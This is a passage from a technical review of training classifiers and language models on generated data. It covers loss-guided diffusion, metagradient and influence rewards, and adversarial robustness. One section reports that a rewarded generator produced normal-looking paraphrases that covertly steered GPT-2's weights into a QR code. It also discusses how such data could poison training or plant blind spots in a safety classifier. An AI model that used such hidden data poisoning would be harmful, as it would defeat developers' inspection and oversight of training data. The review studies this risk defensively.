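where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Up to a common scale, $m_0$ is the average margin by which the new classifier is right on a test example, and $\nu_0 - m_0^2$ is the variance of that margin.

The selection rule affects the error through only a few averages. One of them, $\beta$, measures how much the labels of the selected examples reveal about the direction in which $w_s$ is wrong. If $w_s$ is fairly good, with a cosine of 0.9 between it and the true $w_0$, the product of the label and the input's component in the missing direction averages 0.35 over all examples and 0.76 over the 20% of examples closest to the boundary of $w_s$. Examples near the boundary are more informative because their labels depend on what $w_s$ has missed, while labels far from it mostly follow from what $w_s$ has already captured.

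Even in this model, selecting examples too close to the boundary can reduce the benefit, probably because they hardly vary in the direction that $w_s$ had right, which makes that direction difficult to relearn. The benefit also shrinks when the examples that are hard for $w_s$ differ from those that are hard for the new classifier, which is the paper's argument for updating the feedback during training.

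The theory assumes that every label comes from the true rule, so even an example next to the boundary has the right label. This assumption matters a great deal for generated data because a diffusion model does not guarantee correct labels, especially near the boundary.

### What guidance costs

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared guided generation with pruning a large pool of generated images by entropy. With each method, they added 130,000 images to a classifier's training set, and the pools for pruning held up to 2.4 million. Both methods improved accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, probably because the most extreme images were harmful outliers. The best guided set improved accuracy more than the best pruned set.

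A guided image took 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one, so guidance is faster whenever pruning would discard more than about 45% of the pool. But the fivefold saving over pruning depends on the implementation. Hayden and colleagues generated 6.32 ordinary images per second on eight processors but only 1.01 guided ones. Their diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, and most of the extra time went to passing the gradient back through the network that expands it to full size. At that speed, a developer could generate six ordinary images and keep the hardest one in about the time it takes to make one guided image.

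### Hard but irrelevant

A classifier can be weak on images it will never be used to classify. For example, a model that identifies animals in forest photographs may fail on oil paintings of animals, and loss guidance could then generate only paintings. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signal to address this.

Their method searches for prompts instead of steering individual images. One signal pushes the prompts towards images on which the classifier has high loss. The resulting "adversarial prompts" expose the classifier's weaknesses, but they are inefficient when the developer wants a particular kind of image, because many of the images they produce are unrelated to it. An optional second signal pulls the prompts towards a target distribution. Using both signals gives Guided Adversarial Prompts, which are meant to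 produce images that have high loss and also resemble the target.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on corrupted images, on unseen domains, and on data with spurious correlations, where a feature such as the background predicts the label in training but not in use. They report that it outperformed methods whose prompts were written without feedback from the classifier. The second signal is available only if the developer knows something about the target; otherwise, the loss alone guides generation.

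### Hard or simply wrong

An image that matches the target can still have the wrong label. In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a horse, but a diffusion model prompted for a sorrel generated the plant. Prompted for a carpenter's plane, it generated wooden aeroplanes. Loss guidance would favor these mislabeled images.

The 2023 method relies on label conditioning to prevent this. With loss as the criterion, and with $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the diffusion model's own estimate of the class, the method favours images roughly in proportion to

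$$p(x)\;\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\gamma}}{p_\phi(y \mid x)^{\omega}}$$

Images score highest when the diffusion model assigns them a high probability of belonging to the class and the classifier assigns them a low one. This works only to the extent that the diffusion model represents the class more accurately than the classifier does. If the two models agreed on every image and $\gamma$ equalled $\omega$, the fraction would always be 1 and the label would have no influence. Label conditioning also doesn't help when the diffusion model associates the word with the wrong thing. For that problem, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues rely on the real image in the prompt, which shows the generator the intended object, such as a horse.

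Hayden and colleagues instead limit the guidance strength, choosing a weight at which the classifier's probability for the intended class is lower than on unguided images but still well above zero. This probability can fall to about a third of its unguided value while the images continue to improve the classifier. They found that one weight worked for every class and dataset. The check is indirect, because a low probability is as ambiguous as a high loss. They also compared the generated images with real ones, using FID and related measures. The generated images were closer to real images of their own class than real images of different classes were to each other. This rules out gross failures, but the comparison would miss a modest share of wrong labels.

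The gradient could also add only a faint pattern that confuses this particular classifier, without making the image meaningfully harder. Hayden and colleagues have some evidence against this. They had a vision-language model describe guided images of flowers, extracted the unusual words, and used them to write new prompts. An unguided diffusion model then generated images from those prompts. Training on these images gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for hand-written prompts and 74.1% with no synthetic data. The words would not have preserved a faint pixel pattern, so at least part of the difficulty was in visible features, such as dew on the petals or damaged leaves.

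Retraining repeatedly, as Deliberate Practice does, keeps the feedback current but doesn't correct wrong labels. If the classifier remains uncertain about a mislabelled kind of image, the next round may produce more images like it.

In *GenDataAgent*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) find the real training images for which the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability, and a language model makes small changes to their captions. For example, an Abyssinian cat on a couch becomes one napping on a blanket. They then generate images from the new captions, without steering, using a diffusion model adapted to the real dataset. The hard examples that guide the process are therefore real images, with labels as reliable as the dataset's.

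During training, GenDataAgent then filters out generated images that may not belong to their intended class. For each image, it measures how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's score for that class (the gradient), and how much this changes between three saved versions of the classifier. If the image belongs to the class, the gradient tends to start large and shrink as the classifier learns, so GenDataAgent discards the images in each class whose gradients change least.

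A standard image classifier averaged 85.2% accuracy across six datasets with real data alone and 85.9% with static synthetic data. Choosing hard real images as the starting point raised the average to 86.4%, rewriting the captions then raised it to 86.7%, and filtering raised it to 87.0%. The filter helped mainly on two datasets of fine-grained classes, flowers and birds, adding 0.9 points on each, and made little or no difference on the other four.

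Li and colleagues also tried entropy in place of the probability of the right label, and average accuracy fell by about half a point. This reverses the 2023 result, in which entropy did much better than loss. The difference is small and the datasets are not the same, but a plausible explanation is that real images usually have the right label, so a high loss is good evidence that the classifier finds them hard. Labels on generated images are less reliable, which makes a high loss weaker evidence and entropy the safer signal.

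### When hard examples beat random ones

The most consistent benefit is for classes with few real images. Hayden and colleagues took a strong classifier for ImageNet-LT and added only 24 synthetic images per class:

| Training data | Frequent classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 72.7% | 56.6% | 40.4% | 60.6% |
| Plus unguided images | 71.8% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 61.5% |
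| Plus guided images | 71.4% | 57.7% | 50.0% | 61.9% |

Guidance raised scores on the rare classes by 5.7 points over unguided images but lowered them by about 0.4 points on each of the other groups, so the overall gain was small. Adding 24 images can help a great deal when a class has only 10 real photographs, but they make up just 2% of the data for a class with 1,200.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues got a similar result when they combined the 2023 method with a classifier pretrained on a large set of images and captions. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3% on rare classes and fell from 84.5% to 83.6% on frequent classes, while overall accuracy stayed at about 77%.

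A class can also be common overall but rare in certain settings. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of animals and objects in six settings, such as water or dim light, and some combinations of class and setting have no training images. Accuracy on the worst combination was 32.7% with ordinary synthetic images and 49.2% with entropy guidance, while average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the real images used as prompts, because the unguided version received only text.

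Large gains also appear when the classifier starts with little data of any kind. Hayden and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on four collections of 3,000 to 8,000 images, covering cars, pets, flowers and general objects. Average accuracy was 31.8% with real data alone, 59.9% with unguided images and 82.4% with Longtail Guidance. Guidance accounts for only part of the 22.5-point gap between the last two, because the images also differed in their prompts and timing. The unguided images came from 40 prompt templates, including some for pencil sketches and solarized pictures, and were all generated before training began. The guided images came from a plain request for a photo and were generated in batches throughout training.

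The choice of uncertainty measure mattered little in that experiment. The 82.4% result used the entropy of the averaged prediction from several copies of the classifier's final layer, which had learned to give different answers. Using the entropy of the original classifier's prediction gave 81.7%. Further rounds of generation and training raised the average from 82.4% to 83.3% and then stopped helping.

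Hard examples are also useful when the test images are unusual. The next table compares classifiers for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100, on that dataset's validation photographs and on three other test sets. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers:

| Training data | Validation | Sketch | R | A |
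|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 real images | 88.5% | 37.1% | 60.8% | 33.5% |
| 6.5 million unguided synthetic images | 73.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 17.1% |
| 1.9 million images from Deliberate Practice | 74.3% | 52.0% | 76.6% | 25.9% |

The unguided result comes from earlier work by Sarıyıldız and colleagues, who trained for about six times as many steps, so the comparison is rough. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs, the unguided classifier instead scored higher, at 72.3% to Deliberate Practice's 66.3%. The unguided classifier's accuracy fell only one point from the validation set to ImageNet-V2, while that of the classifier trained on real photographs fell twelve, so the two research groups may have used different versions of that test.

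Training on real photographs still gives much better accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the full ImageNet, it reached 82.6%, compared with 55.1% for Deliberate Practice, which used seven times as many images. Guidance selects from the images a diffusion model can already produce, and a newer model doesn't necessarily offer a wider choice. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared four versions of the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion without guidance. Training on images from version 1.5 gave 59.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100, while the more recent XL version gave only 52.8%. They suspect that the newer models produce less varied images.

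## Can a generator be rewarded for what its data teaches?

Rewards for low loss and for high loss both depend on how well the classifier does on a generated example before training on it. Several methods instead reward the generator for how well the classifier does on real data after training on the generated examples.

This creates two nested problems. In the inner one, a learner with parameters $\phi$ trains on a generated dataset $D$. In the outer one, the generator's parameters $\theta$ change so as to lower the trained learner's loss on real validation data:

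$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim g_\theta}\left[L_{\text{val}}(\phi^*(D))\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^*(D) = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{(x,y) \in D} -\log p_\phi(y \mid x)$$

The learner never trains on the validation data, which affect it only through the examples the generator makes. To keep the computation manageable, practical methods train the learner for a limited number of steps, sometimes only one.

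### What one example is worth

Suppose the learner takes one step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, on an example $i$ whose loss is $\ell_i$. If the step is small, the new validation loss is

$$L_{\text{val}}(\phi - \eta \nabla \ell_i) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\phi) - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

The step therefore lowers the validation loss by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product is positive when a step that helps on the example also helps on the validation data. For a learner with two parameters and a validation gradient of (1, 0), three examples might compare as follows:

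| Generated example | Gradient | Length of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Hard, with the right label | (0.5, 2) | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| Mislabelled | (−2, 0.5) | 2.06 | −2 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the validation loss would fall by 0.001 after a training step on the easy example and by 0.005 after one on the hard example, but rise by 0.02 after one on the mislabelled example. The mislabelled example may have the highest loss, in which case rewarding high loss would lead the generator to produce more like it. Gradient length wouldn't distinguish the mislabelled example from the hard one either, because their gradients are equally long.

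For the company with the chatbot filter, the mislabelled example might be a harmful question about medicines with the label "allowed". Training on it makes the filter more likely to allow such questions, which raises the loss on correctly labelled harmful questions in the validation set, so the example gets a negative score even though nobody has checked its label. If the validation set contains no questions of that kind, the score may be close to zero, and the error can go unnoticed.

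The dot product is an estimate that applies only to a small step from the learner's current parameters, so an example's score changes as the learner improves. It also scores each example separately, so ten copies of a useful question would all get the same score, although the tenth teaches less than the first.

### Backpropagating through the learner's training

The idea of training a generator this way goes back to *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019). Earlier researchers had directly optimised the pixels of a small set of training images, starting with ten images in 2015. Such and colleagues instead trained a network to produce the images.

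Their generator turns random noise and a label into an image. A newly initialised learner trains on these images for a few steps, typically 32 or 128, and then classifies real images from the training set. Every part of this calculation is differentiable, so the gradient of the learner's loss on the real images can pass back through all its updates to the generated images, and then to the generator's parameters. Both networks are trained to lower the learner's loss, and there is no discriminator to make the images look real.

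The generated images did not look real. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, people could often recognise the digits but would not have mistaken them for handwriting. On CIFAR-10, the images were unrecognisable. Even so, after 32 steps on 128 images each, learners trained on generated digits were significantly more accurate on real test digits than learners trained for as many steps on real digits. With more steps, real data worked better.

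If a generator is rewarded for improving the learner, training on an image and its label only has to help the learner. The label doesn't have to be true of the image, and when an unrecognisable image is labelled "ship", it makes little sense to ask whether the label is correct.

The order of the examples mattered too. The best version learned a fixed sequence of 32 batches and outperformed a generator that drew fresh random noise for every image. The outer loss can also discourage mode collapse, since a learner that has seen only 1s cannot recognise other digits. In a small test on MNIST, Such and colleagues added a discriminator and got realistic digits with no visible collapse, while an ordinary GAN collapsed.

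They wanted fast training mainly to compare many network designs with little computation. Among the designs that scored in the top half after 128 steps on generated images, those scores had a rank correlation of 0.56 with accuracy after 100 passes over real data. Three passes over real data gave a correlation of 0.52 and took about nine times as much computation. They then evaluated 800 random designs with generated images and trained the best one fully on real data. Its error was 3.84%, against 3.88% for a search that used real data throughout. That difference is within the variation between repeated training runs, but the search with generated images took 0.67 GPU-days instead of 10.

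Backpropagating through training takes a lot of memory because the computer has to keep a record of every step. Such and colleagues saved only the learner's weights at each step and recalculated the rest, which made the backward pass take about 2.5 times as long as ordinary backpropagation. Training the generator on the large designs in the search was still too slow, so they used small networks with randomly chosen layer widths. The resulting images also worked for the larger designs.

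### One reward per example

Because gradients can't pass through a language model's choice of tokens, the Dataset Policy Gradient, which Thrush and colleagues introduced in April 2026, backpropagates only as far as the weight of each training example and uses reinforcement learning for the rest. In their experiments, the generator is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that paraphrases Wikipedia articles. Each update has five steps:

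1. The generator writes several paraphrases of each article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the learner trains on them, with every paraphrase given a weight of 1 in the loss.
3. The program measures the learner's performance $\Phi$ and works back through its training to calculate each weight's metagradient, $r_i = \partial \Phi / \partial w_i$.
4. The metagradient becomes the reward for paraphrase $i$. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO then makes paraphrases more probable if their reward is above average for their article, and less probable if it is below.
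5. The program discards the trained learner and starts again with the updated generator.

If the learner takes a single step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the reward reduces to the dot product above. Over many steps, it also depends on the order of the examples and on what the learner has learned from the others.

The method is approximate because updating the generator changes which texts appear, while the metagradient measures the effect of changing their weights. Thrush and colleagues treat doubling a text's probability as equivalent to doubling its weight. Both changes have the same effect on the learner's average gradient, but they affect its noise differently, because doubling the probability doubles the text's contribution to the mean squared gradient, whereas doubling the weight quadruples it.

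Their theorem limits the resulting error in the generator's gradient to the order of

$$\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}$$

where $B$ is the learner's batch size and $T$ is its number of training steps. The approximation is therefore good when batches are large and the learning rate is small relative to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the learner uses SGD and that its loss is smooth and convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem makes the method plausible without guaranteeing that it works on a language model.

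The successful experiments also used Adam instead of SGD. Adam rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD, but only Adam gave reliable results, even when the learner took a single step. In one test, the reward was the learner's loss on an arbitrary 32-character identifier that appeared nowhere in the prompts. The generator learned to write the identifier into its paraphrases with Adam, but with SGD it never produced any part of the identifier more often. A plain dot product doesn't accurately measure what an example teaches if the learner's optimiser will rescale the update.

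In another test, the reward was the learner's loss on a set of passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. With Adam, the generator began to translate the English articles into the right language, although the prompt did not mention translation. Thrush and colleagues then trained a model on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured its perplexity on unseen passages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

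| Training text | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 |
| Paraphrases before generator training | 141.0 | 218.4 |
| Generator rewarded for similarity to the target passages | 135.2 | 206.8 |
| Metagradient reward with SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 |
| Metagradient reward with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 |
| Real passages in the target language | 43.8 | 17.9 |

The similarity reward, which compared numerical representations of the texts, had almost no effect. SGD did worse than Adam but clearly had some effect here, even though its generator's output was not in the target language. Real passages were still the best training data.

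### A pattern the text doesn't show

In one experiment, Thrush and colleagues rewarded the generator for changing particular weights in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They chose a 21-by-21 block of the matrix that converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. Each weight had to rise or fall depending on whether the corresponding square of a QR code was black or white. After 96 steps of ordinary training on the paraphrases, the directions in which the weights had moved formed a code that a phone could scan.

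This took 98,304 paraphrases for each of the generator's 200 updates, or nearly 20 million in total. The researchers ran the experiment only once. They used a smaller pattern, the number 67 drawn in a 6-by-7 block, to compare versions of the method. Only the version with Adam and 96 learner steps reproduced every pixel, and that took a second run with different articles.

The paraphrases behind the 67 still looked like ordinary rewritten encyclopedia articles. One printed sample is a fairly coherent biography of a German rally co-driver. But when the generator was rewarded for shrinking the weights of the whole matrix, a sample from later in training had degenerated into strings of unrelated words.

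A developer can find nonsense, repetition and many wrong labels by reading a sample of synthetic data. The 67 experiment shows that text can pass this inspection and still have a precise, intended effect on a model trained on it. Checking what a model learns from the data therefore requires testing trained models, including one with a second architecture that was not used to compute the reward.

Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the method to poison training data. Their demonstration falls short of such an attack because the generator's reward required full access to the learner's weights and training process, the pattern had no known effect on what GPT-2 wrote, and they did not try to plant a blind spot in a safety classifier. An honest developer could still face a milder version, because a generator rewarded only through validation loss may learn to produce text that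 lowers that loss through side effects no reader would notice.

### Influence as the reward

Calculating metagradients over many training steps takes a lot of compute for large models. Two other systems from 2026 instead use an influence score, which estimates how much training on one example would help on the validation data. Both compare the direction of the validation gradient with that of the update that Adam, or its variant AdamW, would make for the example.

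*Optimsyn* uses the score to reward the model that writes the generation rules, called rubrics. This model reads a source document and writes a rubric for it, and a much larger frozen model follows the rubric to write a question and answer. If the pair passes basic validity checks, its influence score becomes the rubric's reward. The scores come from a copy of the learner that has already trained on a tenth of the initial synthetic data.

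To test whether influence predicts usefulness, the researchers drew random subsets of 2,000 and 4,000 synthetic examples and trained a model on each. A subset's total influence explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones, though accuracy levelled off at the highest influence scores. Similarity to the validation data in the model's internal representation predicted the examples' usefulness poorly, consistent with the failure of the similarity reward in the language test.

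The final data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on history questions from 22.8% to 57.0%, compared with 52.8% for the best of nine existing training sets. The results in medicine were more mixed. Among the fine-tuning datasets, the new data ranked first on one of six benchmarks and tied for first on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. MedQA's test split had also served as the validation set, so that score isn't independent evidence. The existing datasets also differ in size and source, so it's hard to tell how much of any gain came from the influence reward.

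*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator and learner together, starting both as copies of the same language model. The generator reads a passage from a science textbook and writes a question with a reference answer, and the learner earns a reward when its own answer matches the reference. A wrong reference answer therefore does the same damage as a flipped label. Some earlier systems rewarded the generator most when the learner got a question right about half the time, but a question can be difficult because it is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong. *INFUSER* instead uses an influence score based on 800 real science questions and recalculates the score as the learner changes.

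Chen and colleagues give an example of how the questions improved. Before training, the generator's question about a passage on cell membranes referred to an equation only by number, and its reference answer was wrong. After 90 rounds, a question on the same passage included the equation and had a correct answer. They acknowledge that many later questions still have flaws.

They compared INFUSER with three other ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter learner. The figures are gains in percentage points over the untrained model:

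| Source of training questions | Maths and physics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size generator, frozen | 2.55 | 6.00 |
| Generator four times as large, frozen | 3.28 | 7.52 |
| The 800 validation questions themselves | 6.13 | 5.83 |
| INFUSER | 7.23 | 7.23 |

The INFUSER gains match the best of three runs that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. The average gains over those runs were 5.41 and 6.19 points, which nearly eliminates the advantage over a frozen generator in general reasoning. In maths and physics, the worst run gained only 2.18 points, less than with the frozen generator. The learner in that run had started giving short answers with little reasoning. Adding maths problems with known answers to the training and validation data made the maths results much more consistent, but slightly lowered the average score in the other subjects.

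Chen and colleagues also lost most of the benefit when they ignored the optimiser. When they replaced the AdamW-based score with one based on plain gradients, the maths and general reasoning results fell back towards those of the frozen generator. This was a single run, but it is consistent with the Dataset Policy Gradients experiments.

The influence score was a poor measure of progress. It fell almost to zero within about the first 20 of 100 rounds, although the learner kept improving. When the researchers froze the learner, the score rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082. Their explanation is that once the learner has trained on questions that address a weakness, more questions of the same kind are worth less. A low score can therefore mean either that the generator has failed or that the learner has already benefited from its questions.

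Both systems score only the direction of an update, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Chen and colleagues do this because the size of a gradient varies with the length of the text. In the two-parameter example, the cosine is 1 for the easy example, 0.24 for the hard one and −0.97 for the mislabelled one. The negative cosine still identifies the wrong label, but the easy example now ranks above the hard one, even though the hard one would have lowered the validation loss five times as much. INFUSER avoids the extreme case, because a question that the learner always answers correctly produces no gradient.

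### Cost, the learner and the validation set

All these methods need more computation than measuring the loss on each example. In one round of INFUSER, the generator writes up to 1,024 questions, and the learner answers each of these and all 800 validation questions eight times. INFUSER also computes a separate gradient for every generated question. Its experiments used eight high-end processors. Optimsyn needed about ten hours on eight processors to handle 20,000 examples. A small safety classifier would need less computation, since it classifies each example in a single pass and its gradients cover far fewer parameters.

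The reward also depends on a particular learner at a particular stage of training. Such and colleagues addressed this dependence by giving the generator a new learner, with random weights and layer widths, in every round. The language-model systems each used one learner for the reward, but some evidence suggests that their data also help other learners. Paraphrases optimised for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 lowered the Spanish perplexity of the base version from 163.0 to 20.2. Those two models are closely related, but *Optimsyn* found that rubrics optimised for a Qwen model also improved a Llama model.

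The validation set determines what counts as improvement, and a small one can mislead. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, Chen and colleagues varied the number of validation questions and measured average accuracy over 14 benchmarks:

| Validation questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (frozen generator) | 33.15% |
| 100 | 32.14% |
| 200 | 32.41% |
| 400 | 33.30% |
| 800 | 33.54% |

Training the generator with 100 or 200 questions gave worse results than keeping it frozen, and training it with 800 improved results by only 0.39 points.

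Using the validation questions indirectly prevented the learner from memorising them. A learner trained directly on the 800 validation questions answered 86.5% of them correctly, but only 38.4% of 9,038 other questions from the same collection. INFUSER's learner answered 41.9% of the validation questions and 39.2% of the others correctly, so on new questions it was only 0.8 points better than the learner trained directly on the validation set.

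None of these language-model studies measured classifier robustness. Thrush and colleagues measured changes in weights, generated text and perplexity, while the other two measured accuracy on question-answering, reasoning and similar benchmarks. For adversarial robustness, a developer would have to include attacked inputs in the validation set, because a gradient from ordinary inputs may not reward examples that help only against attacks.

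The chatbot company's validation set would also need real, correctly labelled borderline requests, and the company has few of these. None of these studies tested how many such requests a small classifier would need.

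## Does generated data make classifiers more robust to attacks and to new conditions?

Studies of image classifiers have measured robustness to both attacks and new conditions, mostly using generators that receive no feedback from the classifier. These unguided results are the baseline for judging loss guidance. If a developer can get the same robustness by generating more images without guidance, then guidance may not be worth the extra computation.

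### Training on the worst case

Changing a pixel value by 8/255 is hard to see, but even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 such values. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, so an attacker lowers it most by moving every value the full 8/255 against the sign of its weight. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score can fall by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would change the score far less, because most of its effects would cancel.

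Adversarial training attacks each training example before the classifier learns from it:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_\phi(y \mid x+\delta)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst permitted change $\delta$. It takes several small gradient steps (ten in most of the experiments below) to increase the classifier's loss, and after each step it clips any pixel change larger than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. The outer minimisation then updates the classifier on the altered image with the original label.

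The inner search, like a generator rewarded for high loss, looks for examples that the classifier gets wrong. The correct label usually stays the same because the permitted change is too small to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. A classifier trained on few examples has small random errors in its weights. On ordinary images these errors largely cancel across thousands of pixels, but an attacker can change each pixel so that the errors add up. On CIFAR-10, one large network reached a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 65.87% with extra real images and 57.14% without them. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures.

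### Making more of 50,000 photographs

Gowal and colleagues tested whether a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images could replace the missing data. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a diffusion model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 images.
2. The diffusion model generates new images without being told a class, and the ordinary classifier, which is 95.68% accurate on real test images, labels them. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels.
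3. A new classifier goes through adversarial training on the real and generated images together.

A mixing weight $\alpha$ balances the two sources:

$$\alpha \, L_{\text{adv}}(\text{real}) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}}(\text{generated})$$

To test the result, they ran a series of attacks much stronger than the one used in training, with the same limit of 8/255 per pixel value:

| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million, longer training |
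|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (WRN-28-10) | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| Large (WRN-70-16) | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

The large network gained 8.96 percentage points in all, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 85.29% to 88.74%. Most of the gain came from the first million images. The run in the last column also made five times as many passes through the data, so the extra 99 million images may not account for all of the remaining improvement. These 2021 results relied on an early diffusion model, so 66.10% may not be the limit of the approach.

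Generated data helped less where real data were plentiful. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million real photographs, adding 5 million generated images raised a large network's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% against attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255. A smaller network gained only 0.18 percentage points.

Gowal and colleagues argue that a generator can add to the images it learned from because its output fills gaps that ordinary augmentation leaves. They blended pairs of training photographs and searched for each blended image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other blended images. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 90% of the blended images, compared with 29% of images from the diffusion model. Another 29% of the diffusion model's images were nearest to a test image, which the generator had never seen.

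### Better generators

The quality of the generator matters as much as the number of images. Gowal and colleagues added a million images from each of five generators to the medium network's training data:

| Source of added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 55.51% |
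| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even the fitted normal distributions, which produce coloured blurs, helped slightly when real images made up 80% of each batch. The diffusion model did best, even though StyleGAN2 had a better FID.

BigGAN's images were too easy to classify. When the medium network trained on them alone, its robust accuracy was 51.61 points lower on real test images than on new BigGAN images. With the diffusion model, the gap was 5.74 points. Gowal and colleagues suspect that BigGAN's images lacked variety. Their selection may have contributed, because they generated 5 million BigGAN images and kept only those the ordinary classifier labelled most confidently, but did not filter the diffusion model's images this way. Keeping the most confident images selects for low loss, which favours easy examples, as AC-GAN's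 class term does.

### When robustness carries over to real images

A classifier can be robust on generated images and still fail on real ones. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, derive a limit on the difference. They define a classifier's average robustness on a distribution $D$ as the average distance from an example to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong:

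$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\inf_{h(x') \ne y} d(x, x')\right]$$

If the real distribution $D$ and the generated distribution $\tilde D$ contain the classes in the same proportions, then for any classifier $h$

$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D, \tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing real and generated images of the same class.

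The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a generated image lies 2 units from its real partner, and an attacker has to move the generated image at least 10 units to fool the classifier. The attacker must then move the real image at least 8 units. If a shorter move fooled the classifier, the resulting image would be less than 2 + 8 = 10 units from the generated image, which contradicts the assumption. Averaging over all the pairs gives the bound.

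The theorem limits the change in the average distance from an image to the nearest error, but classifiers with the same average distance can differ in robust accuracy. If every image is 9/255 from the nearest error, an attack limited to 8/255 never succeeds, so robust accuracy is 100%. If half the images are already misclassified (distance 0) and the other half are 18/255 away, the average is still 9/255 but robust accuracy is 50%.

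The conditional Wasserstein distance is also difficult to estimate from samples of real images. Sehwag and colleagues instead train a discriminator to separate real from generated images while an attacker alters both, and measure how quickly its accuracy falls towards 50% as the permitted change grows. An ordinary discriminator is little use for comparing generators because it recognises even the best generator's images 98% of the time, but the generators differ clearly under attack. The resulting score ranked seven generators in the same order as the robust accuracy they produced on CIFAR-10, whereas FID placed them 1.7 positions off on average.

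In the same test, a small network trained on a million diffusion images had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on real test images, compared with 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real photographs. Training it on a million images from any of the other six generators, all GANs, gave a lower robust accuracy than training on the real photographs, between 32.4% and 45.0%.

Choosing among the diffusion images helped much less than choosing the right generator. Sehwag and colleagues generated 15 million images and kept the 10 million that their discriminator scored as most like real photographs. Training on these instead of 10 million randomly chosen images raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 0.1 points on a small network and 0.3 points on a larger one.

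### Wrong labels and attacked labels

Pseudo-labels are another possible source of error. Sehwag and colleagues found that three classifiers, each at least 98.5% accurate on real test images, disagreed on up to 10% of the generated ones. Some of these images were of poor quality or hard even for a person to label. They discarded an image if two of the classifiers chose different labels and neither was at least 90% confident. This filtering improved robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

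Using a much less accurate labeller also reduced robustness surprisingly little. When Gowal and colleagues used one that was 74.47% accurate on real test images, the medium network reached 58.15%, compared with 60.73% with the better labeller and 54.44% with no generated images.

Loss guidance could produce more harmful label errors. Gowal and colleagues' analysis assumes that the generator never produces an adversarial example for the labelling classifier. Such an image might lie within 8/255 of a real image of a cat but be labelled "dog", so the training data would contain conflicting labels in the same small region. An unguided generator is very unlikely to produce one by chance, since even strong attacks that can only query a classifier need thousands of attempts.

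A generator that follows the gradient of the loss of the classifier that labels its images could produce such images much more often. A developer could reduce this risk by taking the label from the generator's prompt or using a different model to label the images.

### A direct test of guidance

Generating a million CIFAR-10 images took Sehwag and colleagues 23.8 hours on four graphics processors, so 100 million would have taken 99 days. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) tried to get more robustness from each image.

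Their theory concerns two classes whose examples follow normal distributions centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A simple classifier, trained on $n$ real examples, labels synthetic examples drawn from similar distributions centred at $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$. A larger $c$ puts the synthetic classes further apart. The final classifier uses the average of every example multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and under certain conditions its error under attack is at most 0.1% if the number of synthetic examples $\tilde n$ satisfies

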